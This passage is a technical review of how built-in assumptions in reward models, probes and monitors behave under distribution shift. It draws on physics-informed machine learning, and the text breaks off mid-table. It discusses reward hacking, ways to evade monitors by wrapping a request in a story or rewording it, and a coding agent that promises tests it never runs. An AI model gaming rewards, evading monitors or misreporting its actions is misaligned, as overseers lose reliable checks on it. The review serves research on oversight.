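# Expert-Designed Structure in Reward Models, Probes and Monitors: When It Helps and When It Hurts Under Distribution Shift

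## Reward models, probes and monitors, and how people build assumptions into them

An oversight model is a machine-learning model that scores, reads or flags the behaviour of another AI system. Developers rely on these models because a language model in training produces far more answers than any team could grade, and a public service receives far more requests than any team could screen. The three kinds covered here are reward models, probes and monitors. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its answers. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A monitor is a classifier that flags harmful content in a system's inputs, outputs or written reasoning.

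Reward models, probes and monitors all eventually meet inputs that their builders didn't anticipate. Builders often prepare for this by adding their own knowledge, such as a list of harms, a set of grading criteria or a belief about which properties of an answer should count. A structural prior is an assumption of this kind that people build into a model before or during training, through its features, architecture, loss, training data or instructions. The practice is older than language models. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) defined a field around learning from data together with knowledge that exists before and independently of the data. Much of that work concerns physical systems, where the added knowledge is a law of nature.

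### Three oversight models at work

A reward model usually starts from comparisons. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick one, and developers then fit a model whose scores agree with the choices. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B on a prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores r:

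P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters chose score above the ones they rejected. The comparisons do not record the raters' reasons. Zhao describes raters who often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out important qualifications, which makes length a good predictor of preference. Another model trained against the score can then produce answers that are longer but no more useful.

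For a probe, take the classifiers that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built to flag requests for help with cyber-attacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. The simplest probe takes the lists x₁ … xₙ from one middle layer, multiplies each by the same learned weights w, and averages the results:

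score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

If the score passes a threshold, the service can intervene. The probe adds little computation because Gemini computes the activations anyway. But a probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones because the formula averages over tokens. Ninety harmful tokens make up most of a 100-token prompt but only one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, where they have almost no effect on the average.

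The same team compared its probes with a monitor that is itself a language model. Software attaches each user request to a fixed detection prompt and reads the verdict from the model's reply. Such a monitor has much broader knowledge than a probe but costs far more to run. One difficulty is that users can disguise an attack by wrapping it in a story, as the team did to build one of its test sets. Another is that a student on a security training platform may phrase a question much as an attacker would.

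### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe the mistakes of a probe or monitor. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it does. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers false alarms and increases misses. How to balance them depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 10% miss rate lets ten of them through, while a 1% false-alarm rate means it flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Both rates are measured on a particular set of test data, and either can change when the inputs do.

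A reward model is harder to check, because nobody can look up the right score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the quality that developers actually want and r̃ for the score they can compute, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Because r* can't be observed, experimenters train on a proxy score and check the result against a stronger, independent reference score that they don't train on. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it should measure falls or stays the same. In an experiment, the proxy score rises but the reference score does not. The check depends on the reference score being independent, because one that shares the proxy's assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes.

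### Five places where structure enters

Surveys of physics in machine learning classify priors by where they enter the system. *Machine Learning with Physics Knowledge for Prediction* (Watson, Song and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes datasets, objectives and models. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division and lists input features alongside data. With language models, people can also state an assumption in plain text, which brings the number of entry points to five.

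People can build assumptions into a model through their choice of input features. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) wanted models trained on a cold climate to work in a warm one. Warm air can hold much more water vapour, so specific humidity (the share of the air's mass that is vapour) reaches values in a warm climate that never occur in a cold one. They replaced it with relative humidity, which is specific humidity divided by the most the air can hold at its temperature, and which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in either climate. Probe designers make a comparable choice when they take activations from one middle layer, assuming that whatever distinguishes a harmful request is present there.

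**Architecture.** The kinetic energy of a robot arm is ½vᵀMv, where v holds the joint velocities and M, the inertia matrix, describes how the arm's mass resists motion. This energy must be positive whenever the arm moves, but an ordinary network trained to output M could produce a matrix that makes it negative. Piccinini and colleagues describe a design, the Deep Lagrangian Network, that outputs a triangular matrix L with positive numbers on its diagonal and sets M = LLᵀ. The energy is then ½‖Lᵀv‖², which is positive whenever the arm moves, whatever the network has learned. The designer of a probe makes a similar choice when deciding how to combine the tokens. A designer who averages them assumes that harm is spread through the text, while one who takes the maximum assumes that a few tokens are enough to reveal it. Kramár and colleagues designed probes around the maximum for long prompts,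 although a long harmless text has more chances to produce a stray high score.

**Loss penalty.** The loss is the number that training drives down. Sato, Shimada and colleagues (2026), in *Physics2Weight*, give the usual form for a physics-informed neural network, a network that approximates the solution of a physical equation:

loss = λ₁ · (error in the equation) + λ₂ · (error in the starting state) + λ₃ · (error at the boundaries)

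The weights λ set how heavily the loss penalizes each violation. A reward-model designer who distrusts length could likewise add a term that grows with the correlation between score and length. When the Gemini team set its probes' thresholds, it similarly gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Those weights apply after the probe is trained, whereas a loss penalty applies during training, but both build a human judgement into the classifier.

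**Training data.** Robotics groups generate demonstrations in a physics simulator so that the training motions obey the simulator's mechanics. Piccinini and colleagues point out that such data do not constrain the finished model's outputs and are only as good as the simulator. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity specialists collected and labelled "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The labels reflect how the specialists distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out.

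People can build in assumptions through **written instructions or criteria**. Sato and colleagues prompt a language model to write a network's weights directly. In the prompt, they list properties of the true solution, such as conservation laws, and specify that a network violating any of them counts as physically incorrect even if its error is small. A monitor's detection prompt similarly describes what counts as harm, and a rubric lists weighted criteria for grading an answer. *WorldPhy* (2026) uses a reward model for robot videos that must give a reason and then a 0 or a 1 for each criterion, such as whether connected parts stay attached and move only as their joints allow.

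### Hard and soft constraints

These priors differ in how far data can override them. A model cannot violate a hard constraint, whatever data it is trained on. A soft constraint is a penalty or preference that enough data can override. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, note that a penalty in the loss does not guarantee compliance everywhere, either during training or afterwards. They train a network to predict a battery's behaviour under rules such as an energy balance (total heat equals reversible heat plus irreversible heat), and give each rule a tolerance r. As r approaches zero, the rule becomes a hard constraint, and when r is large, the rule has no effect. The network learns r from the data along with everything else, so the data help determine how strictly each rule applies.

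Most oversight models have no such setting, and developers can easily impose a hard constraint by accident. A probe that receives only one layer can never use information that layer lacks, however many examples its developers collect. Training examples are a soft constraint. Written criteria can be either hard or soft. A language model with a detection prompt may still flag something the prompt never mentions, but a rubric with fixed arithmetic can't count anything outside its criteria.

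In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a fixed rubric to judge whether AI-generated videos obey everyday physics. Before anyone watches a video, the rubric lists the visible signs that will count as violations. The physics score is 5 if none appears. Otherwise, the most serious failure caps the score at 4, 3, 2 or 1, and additional serious failures lower it further. An item fails only if one of its listed signs is on screen, so a person can check each failure by looking at the video, but a fault with no listed sign doesn't affect the score. By design, the items also judge the direction and order of a change but never its rate. For example, one caption describes a desk lamp that lights when its key switch turns, and a lamp that brightened at an absurd speed would pass.

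That is a blind spot, meaning a kind of failure that an oversight model cannot detect because its structure has no way to represent it. Applying the same rubric more carefully, or to more videos, would not help.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, which are then out-of-distribution. Zhao writes the error in use as a sum:

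error in use = error on the training distribution + cost of the change in distribution

Testing on held-out examples from the training distribution estimates only the first term. The size of the other depends on what has changed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs are new but the relation between input and label stays the same. A request for help with a break-in is harmful whether it stands alone or sits inside a million tokens of code. Under concept shift, that relation changes, so the same input deserves a different label. Detailed questions about a software flaw may be dangerous one week and routine the next, once everyone has installed the fix. Concept shift can make a prior false even if it was correct on the training data.

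Optimisation-induced shift arises because another model is trained to score well on the oversight model. Developers usually restrain that training with a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. Zhao derives where it leads if the optimisation is perfect:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by one point. At β = 0.5, this error alone multiplies the answer's odds against a correctly scored rival by e², about 7. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. So answers that were rare in the comparison data can become common in use because the reward model scores them too high. People select for a monitor's errors in a similar way when they reword a request until it passes.

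### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that correct structure removes shortcuts that fail in other environments. Zhao illustrates the problem with a toy model in which each input has a core feature, which determines the label in every environment, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in training. A model that uses only this feature will be right 95% of the time in training, but wrong 95% of the time in an environment where agreement drops to 5%. If all the training data come from environments with the same rate of agreement, the data contain no sign of this problem. A designer who knows which feature is spurious can remove it, which prevents that particular failure.

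Physicists and engineers have hoped for the same benefit from known physical laws. The review *Physics-informed machine learning* suggested that architectures which automatically satisfy physical invariants might generalise better, and Watson and colleagues describe a prior as a filter that leaves a smaller space to search. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that a robot model with a penalty for breaking the equations of motion will keep velocities continuous even on unfamiliar motions, because it does not have to learn continuity from examples. This is plausible, but a penalty is only a soft constraint, so it does not guarantee continuity.

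The rival expectation is that structure captures what its designers thought of and hides the rest. Wang and colleagues treat every evaluator as a form of compression that reduces many properties of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. Answers that differ in important ways can therefore receive the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument may be tied, for example, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Adding a criterion separates some of these pairs but not others. It may even leave the people in charge worse off, because a long list of passed criteria looks reassuring.

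Similarly, in physical modelling, Piccinini and colleagues warn that inaccurate assumptions can introduce a bias that more data cannot remove, and that priors can do harm when the assumed equations omit the main sources of error, such as friction or contact.

Both expectations can be true of the same model. For example, a reward model that ignores length might rely on a confident tone instead. The disagreement is over which effect is larger in practice, and whether developers would notice. Settling it requires comparing models with and without the structure under the same distribution shift, using a reference score that does not share the structure.

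### What physics can and cannot stand in for

Physics is useful for that comparison because its laws are known, so an experimenter can say whether a prior is true, false or incomplete. That is seldom possible for a statement about what makes an answer good. The experimenter can also choose the exact size of the shift, which can't be done with human preferences. Beucler and colleagues ran climate simulations with the surface 4 kelvin colder and 4 kelvin warmer than a reference close to today's climate. In two of their three atmospheric models, they could train on the cold version and test on the warm one, a gap of 8 kelvin.

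Two differences limit what carries over to oversight. First, human criteria are only approximate. Energy is conserved in every experiment, but "a good answer states its uncertainty" is true of most questions and silly for some. Raters also disagree, and Zhao stresses that using the Bradley–Terry formula does not imply that human values really lie on a single scale. Building in a rule of thumb as a hard constraint is therefore riskier than building in a conservation law.

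The second is that nature does not optimise against the model. A warmer climate may carry a humidity model outside its training range, but the atmosphere does not drift towards the states in which the model errs most, whereas a language model trained on a reward model's score can drift towards the outputs that the reward model misjudges most. Success in physics is therefore evidence about new inputs and, to a lesser degree, about changed relations. Evidence about optimisation-induced shift has to come from experiments in which something is being optimised against the score.

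## What theory says about correct and incorrect assumptions

Suppose an experimenter has measured y at x = 1 and x = 2, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and wants to predict y at x = 10. The distance from the measured points to x = 10 represents distribution shift. Model A assumes that y = bx, a straight line through the origin. Model B fits y = bx + cx², which allows a curve. Model A is model B with the hard constraint c = 0.

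Fitting A by least squares gives b = (y₁ + 2y₂)/5. Model B has two unknowns and two points, so its curve passes through both exactly. At x = 10 the predictions are:

A: 2y₁ + 4y₂

B: −80y₁ + 45y₂

The variances of independent errors add, so noise gives model A a typical error of 0.1 × √(2² + 4²) ≈ 0.45 and model B a typical error of 0.1 × √(80² + 45²) ≈ 9.2. If the true relationship is y = x, both models are correct on average, but A's typical error is about a twentieth of B's.

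Now suppose the truth is y = x + 0.2x², so the true values at 1, 2 and 10 are 1.2, 2.8 and 30. At x = 10, A predicts 2 × 1.2 + 4 × 2.8 = 13.6 on average, which is 16.4 too low. B predicts 30 on average, so its only error is still the noise error of 9.2.

A's problem is hard to detect from the training data. A's line misses the two points by 0.16 and 0.08 on average, which is about what noise of 0.1 would produce. Even an experimenter who knew the exact noise level and ran a standard test at the 5% significance level would reject A only about 43% of the time.

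Making a slightly false assumption can still be better than not making it. For a general curvature c, A's average error at x = 10 is 82c, so A beats B whenever c is below about 0.11. B also makes an assumption, that there is no cubic term. If the truth were y = x + 0.01x³, B would be off by 7.2 on average, even though its training residuals would be exactly zero.

The prior determines the prediction where there are no data. More measurements sometimes help. Ten at each point would make A's misfit obvious, but only because this curve already bends between x = 1 and x = 2. If the true curve were straight up to x = 2 and bent only afterwards, no number of measurements at those two points could show that A was wrong.

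### What a correct symmetry gains

Symmetry is one kind of knowledge that people can state more exactly than "the line is straight". A model is invariant to a transformation if applying it to the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if the output changes in a matching way. For example, if a model outputs an arrow showing which way a car in a photograph is facing, rotating the photograph also rotates the arrow. Designers can build either property into an architecture as a hard constraint.

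*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proved that building a correct symmetry into a model strictly lowers its expected error. Earlier theory had mostly given upper bounds on error, which were tighter for symmetric models but did not show whether those models had lower error on an ordinary problem.

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a language model that grades answers scores one answer 0.7 when it appears first in a pair and 0.5 when it appears second. The answer's true quality is 0.9 in either position, and both positions are equally common. The mean squared error is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10. Averaging the two scores gives 0.6, with a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. The reduction of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 by which each score differs from the average, so it would be the same whatever the answer's true quality was.

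In general, any predictor f splits into a symmetric part f̄, found by averaging f over all the transformations, and a remainder f⊥, which averages to zero. The theorem is:

error(f) − error(f̄) = average of ‖f⊥‖²

Let f̄ be the average of f over the transformed versions of each input, and let f⊥ be f minus f̄. The true function is symmetric, so its difference from f̄ is symmetric too. Expanding the squared error of f produces a cross term, the product of that symmetric difference and f⊥, which averages to zero as long as each input is as likely as its transformed versions. The average squared error of f therefore exceeds that of f̄ by the average square of f⊥, which is positive unless f was already symmetric.

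For linear regression, the size of the benefit has an exact formula. Take n training examples, d inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and noise of variance σ². When n is greater than d + 1, enforcing the symmetry lowers the expected error by

σ² · k / (n − d − 1)

where k is the number of dimensions that the symmetry rules out. With ten inputs whose order is irrelevant, all ten weights must be equal, which rules out nine dimensions. At n = 20 and σ² = 1 the saving is 9/9 = 1. A mirror symmetry in a single input rules out one dimension and saves only 0.11. With 110 examples, the savings shrink to 0.09 and 0.01. Correct structure is worth most when data are scarce and the structure excludes a lot. A companion paper, *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021), takes the question to kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between inputs.

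The general result requires the transformations to form a compact group, which roughly means that they can be chained and undone and that they stay bounded. The truth and the test inputs must also be exactly symmetric. If the answer in the grading example always appeared first in use, for example, averaging would raise the squared error from 0.04 to 0.09. The result holds for any predictor, regardless of its training, so it covers a shift between training and use as long as the data in use are symmetric.

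Presentation order is one of the few exact symmetries that a designer can build into an oversight model. Rewording is only an approximate symmetry, even though a harmful request stays harmful when someone rephrases it, because small edits can add up to a change in meaning. If a monitor had to give the same score to any two texts that differ by one innocuous edit, it would also have to give the same score to the first and last texts in a long chain of such edits, and those might be a chemistry lesson and a recipe for a weapon.

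### What an incorrect symmetry costs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, worked out what happens when a symmetry holds for some inputs and not for others. For example, in a digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns, the symmetry is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 when turned upside down. It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. A 4 becomes a shape that never occurs in the data, and they call the symmetry extrinsic in that case.

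Assuming an incorrect symmetry puts a lower bound on a model's error. An invariant classifier must give the same label to all inputs that the transformations connect, so at best it picks the most common label in each connected set and gets the rest wrong. Its minimum error is the share of all the data that falls outside these majorities. For example, if 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data, a classifier that ignores rotation must get at least half of them wrong, so its error is at least 10%. When the output is a number, the best single prediction for a connected set is the average of the true values, and the minimum mean squared error on that set is their variance.

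In the paper's tests, a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections scored 92.5% on printed digits, against 96.6% for an ordinary network. Almost all of the lost accuracy was on 6s and 9s, of which the invariant network recognised 63% and 76%. Its overall score was slightly above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, probably because an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6 in every font. The researchers also trained a robot on a mixture of two tasks: stacking blocks, where left and right don't matter, and sorting them to the left or right, where they do. The success rate of a mirror-symmetric controller closely followed the predicted ceiling as the mixture changed.

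The architecture sets the error floor, so collecting more data won't lower it. Developers can at least detect it, because the errors show up on ordinary test data.

Extrinsic symmetry produces no such floor, but it can still make a problem harder. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey. A mirror image would put the left side's shades on the right, which never happened in the data, so no example contradicted the symmetry. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time and the symmetric one 71.5%. The ordinary network could distinguish left from right directly, but the symmetric one had to learn which of ten shades belonged to which side.

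The paper gives a smaller case with four points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly using their third coordinate. A linear classifier that must ignore the sign of that coordinate can get at most three right, because what remains is an exclusive-or problem, in which the label depends on a combination of the other two coordinates. (Linear probes can fail on combinations of features for a similar reason.)

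Wang and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, the extrinsic case is more worrying. Suppose a classifier for detecting 6s has invariance to half-turns built in, and its training data contain no 9s. Its training and held-out errors can both be zero, but when 9s appear in use, it has to classify every one as a 6. An ordinary network might also misclassify them, but it wouldn't have to. As with the line that bends only after x = 2, the assumption is false only outside the data. If the new inputs were upside-down 6s instead, the same constraint would produce the right answer every time.

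### Rewards that leave something out

A reward that omits an attribute is also invariant to it, usually without anyone having intended this. If a reward measures completeness but not accuracy, two equally complete answers get the same score however accurate they are. For a fixed set of answers, the omission sets a minimum error, as in the digits example. Training another model on the reward makes the problem worse because training changes the answers.

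Suppose a model has 10 units of effort to divide between completeness c and accuracy a, so c + a = 10. The true value of an answer is √c + √a, and the proxy score counts only c.

| Completeness c | Accuracy a | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first, raising the proxy score also raises the true value, because accuracy already gets plenty of effort and moving some to completeness improves the answers. The true value peaks when effort is split evenly between the two, then falls. By c = 8 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before training, even though the proxy score has risen throughout.

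Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility increases with each one. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and an optimiser raises the proxy towards its highest reachable level.

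The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could slightly reduce an omitted attribute, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded one, and score higher.

For any level of utility u, however low, the main theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimising the proxy leaves the person at or below u. The first is that the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. Conversely, the theorem shows that if compactness fails for some level of utility, there is a proxy that an optimiser can pursue without this guaranteed loss.

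The proof starts with the set of all possible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Slightly lowering the omitted attribute in that state and raising a rewarded one produces a new state that scores higher than every state in the set, so its utility must be below u. An optimiser that keeps increasing the proxy score will eventually pass the highest score in the set, and from then on the person's utility is below u.

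Both conditions matter in the effort example. If the true value were c + a, moving effort between c and a would not change it, and compactness would fail because c could rise without limit as a fell. Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns, which the square roots provide. The second condition does not hold in the table, because accuracy cannot go below zero and so the true value never falls below 3.16. Results can become arbitrarily bad only if an omitted attribute can do unlimited harm, as confident false claims might if people acted on them.

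Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the optimiser can hold all the omitted attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the table this would rule out any improvement, since the whole budget is already in use. The other remedy is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whatever currently brings the most value per unit of resource. At c = 2 that is completeness, so the original proxy is right at first, but by c = 5 it is wrong. People therefore have to notice this change in time, and the guarantee assumes that the optimiser moves slowly compared with their updates and doesn't waste resources.

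Several of the assumptions don't hold for reward models used on language models. Developers stop training early or penalise movement away from a reference model, so the optimiser doesn't reach the highest possible score. More is not always better, because an answer can be too long for the question. The budget isn't fixed, because training can make a model more capable. Suppose total effort doubles to 20 during training and all of it goes into completeness. The true value is then √20 = 4.47, the same as the best split of the original 10. A developer who checked a reference score would see an improvement over 4.24 and might never learn that an even split of the new budget would have given 6.32.

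*The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers a reward that depends only on a model's text, when the user cares only about what the model does. For example, a coding agent might promise to run the tests before each change and then not run them. The paper's theorem states that promised compliance will exceed actual compliance on average. It is true that such a reward can't distinguish between two agents that write the same text and act differently, but this alone doesn't show that agents will promise more than they do. That conclusion also requires the assumption that training favours text that sounds helpful, which is plausible but has to be measured.

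*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward that includes too much. In its main example, an agent can reach a final goal worth M, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward also gives M/20 for each step at an intermediate goal that has no value of its own. If a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns about M/1,000 per step, and staying at the intermediate goal earns fifty times as much. So adding a criterion to a reward is not automatically safer than leaving one out. A designer who rewards steps that look useful has to know that the agent can't collect those rewards indefinitely.

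### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Developers often learn a reward from people's behaviour instead of writing it by hand. This general approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, still requires developers to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule that connects what people want with what they do. The Bradley–Terry formula is one such rule for a choice between two answers.

Imagine raters whose choices depend on quality but also lean towards length:

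P(A preferred to B) = σ(difference in quality + 0.5 × difference in length)

If raters choose between responses by the score "quality + 0.5 × length", a Bradley–Terry reward model will learn that score given enough comparisons, and it will fit the data perfectly. The comparisons would look the same whether the raters were biased towards length or really preferred it, so distinguishing the two requires an outside assumption, such as the causal assumptions that some reward-model designers use.

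Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. They assume unlimited data and an agent that moves between a finite number of states. In the stricter of their two tests, an error is harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies (ways of behaving) in the same order as the true reward.

The model that treats people as perfectly optimal is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model is more robust. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β is how reliably they pick the best action. A wrong β does no harm, because doubling β changes behaviour in the same way as doubling every reward, and rescaling rewards doesn't change how they rank policies. But neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate (the factor by which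 people value a reward less for each step they wait) or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct reward, although their 2022 paper had presumed that it would. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

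A numerical version of their three-state example shows how this happens. A person can go straight to a destination, for a reward of 1, or stop on the way, for a reward of 0. The person's discount factor is 0.99, and they go straight there, but the algorithm inferring their reward assumes a factor of 0.98. One reward function that fits the behaviour under this assumption gives 1 for the direct route, −980 for arriving at the stop and +1,000 for leaving it. With a factor of 0.98, the detour is worth −980 + 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so the direct route is better, as observed. With the correct factor of 0.99, the detour is worth −980 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10, so an agent trained on this reward with that factor would take the detour that the person always avoids.

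A wrong assumption about how the world works can reverse a reward. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid whose floor is slippery, so that a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. One reward could give 1 for each of those outcomes. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so an observer can't distinguish them from the agent's behaviour there. On a floor that isn't slippery, moving right gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

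These are worst cases, and a sensible algorithm would not choose a reward of −980 followed by +1,000 first. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would settle on "1 for the direct route, nothing for the rest" and be correct. Built-in structure can therefore repair the damage from a wrong behavioural model, but only if the true reward has that structure. In an example from the 2022 paper, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which policies are best.

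Some experimental evidence is also reassuring. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. It also cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that rules out the simplest way of avoiding the problem by learning the behavioural model from data. An algorithm that learns the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, preferring whichever pair is simplest overall, will always have degenerate solutions available.

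The discount result matters little for a language reward model that scores a whole answer once, because there are no later rewards to discount. It matters more for agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reward models instead go wrong in their assumption about raters, who get tired, disagree with one another and can't check every claim. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the resulting error.

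Where developers put the assumption also matters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry formula built into its loss, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two when the true preferences depart from Bradley–Terry by a small amount δ. DPO's bias is proportional to δ, while a large enough reward model absorbs most of the error and leaves a remainder proportional to δ². At δ = 0.08, that is roughly 0.08 against 0.006. In the paper's simulations, RLHF's advantage grew with δ for networks at least 1,024 units wide, but at a width of 256 both methods deteriorated about equally. RLHF has no such advantage if raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly but favour longer answers, as in the example above, because δ is then zero and both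 methods learn that preference.

### When the optimiser chooses the test point

In the opening example, somebody else chose to predict at x = 10. In RLHF, the training process determines the prediction points through optimisation-induced shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the misspecification as decision-dependent, because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

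*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts this into a formula by writing the learned reward as a weighted sum of a true part q and a spurious part s:

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, and α = 0.6. People would accept the first 80% of the time (q = 0.8), and it has no spurious appeal (s = 0). They would accept the second 40% of the time (q = 0.4), but it has high spurious appeal (s = 1). Their rewards are 0.48 and 0.64. With a penalty strength of 0.1 on moving away from the original model, training multiplies the odds of the second answer by e^(0.16/0.1), or about 5, and true acceptance falls from 60% to about 47%. With a penalty strength of 1, it falls only to about 58%. The paper gives a different two-answer example in which training lowers true acceptance even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.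 This mechanism only requires the spurious part of the reward to favour the wrong answers. It doesn't require a shared budget or unlimited optimisation, as the omitted-attribute theorem does.

The distance that Skalse and Abate use gives a guarantee that holds however hard the optimiser works. If the learned reward is within distance d of the true one, switching to any policy that scores higher under the learned reward can lower the true reward by at most a fixed multiple of d, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. But calculating d requires the true reward, and their theorems about discount rates and slippery floors show that a small error in the assumptions about people does not guarantee a small d. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes finding the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe as one of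 the most important open problems in the field.

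## Simulation experiments where the physical law is known exactly

When researchers generate data by solving an equation on a computer, the data satisfy that equation exactly. If a model trained to obey the equation still fails on new inputs, the failure can't be due to a false assumption. The symmetry theorems concern assumptions that the architecture enforces for every input. Most physics-informed models instead use a penalty for breaking the law, and it is less obvious that this penalty will help anywhere outside the training data, even when the law is true.

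### How a residual penalty works

The Poisson equation describes, for example, the steady temperature of a material that a source heats while the heat spreads out. In one dimension it is

−D · u″(x) = f(x)

where f is the heat source, D measures how easily heat spreads, and u″ is the curvature of the temperature u. A network receives f and D and outputs a guess û. Anyone can check the guess without knowing the true temperature, by putting û into the left-hand side and subtracting f. The mismatch is called the residual, and it is zero everywhere if û solves the equation. A residual penalty adds its average square to the loss:

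loss = α · average of ‖û − u‖² + (1 − α) · average of ‖−D·û″ − f‖²

The first term needs solved examples and the second needs only the equation. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

A correct solution makes both terms zero, but they weight errors differently. If the guess is wrong by a·sin(2πkx), a wave of height a that completes k cycles across the material, the residual is D(2πk)² times as large as the error. Because the penalty squares the residual, an error with ten cycles adds 10,000 times as much to it as an error of the same height with one cycle. An error that is the same everywhere adds nothing, because a constant has no curvature. The penalty therefore mostly corrects fine detail, and only the data term can correct a temperature that is uniformly too high.

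### Penalties under increasing shift

In *Residuals Are Not Enough*, Kotchourko, Totounferoush and colleagues (2025) tested whether this penalty helps a network trained once and reused on many problems. They trained two copies of a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field as a sum of waves, on about 98,000 solved examples. The examples came from the Poisson equation, the advection–diffusion equation (a substance spreads while a current carries it along) and the Helmholtz equation (which describes waves). They trained one copy only on the solutions and the other with equal weight on the solutions and the residual.

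The researchers then tested both copies on coefficients increasingly far from the training range. For the Poisson equation, D ranged from 1 to 5 in training, and the four tests used 1 to 2.5, 2.5 to 7.5, 7.5 to 12.5 and 15 to 20. The error is relative to the size of the true solution, so a network that output zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

| Equation | Training | No shift | Slight shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
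|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Data only | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Poisson | With penalty | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Advection–diffusion | Data only | 0.0068 | 0.043 | 0.88 | 1.89 |
| Advection–diffusion | With penalty | 0.0025 | 0.026 | 1.27 | 4.14 |
| Helmholtz | Data only | 0.0040 | 0.245 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
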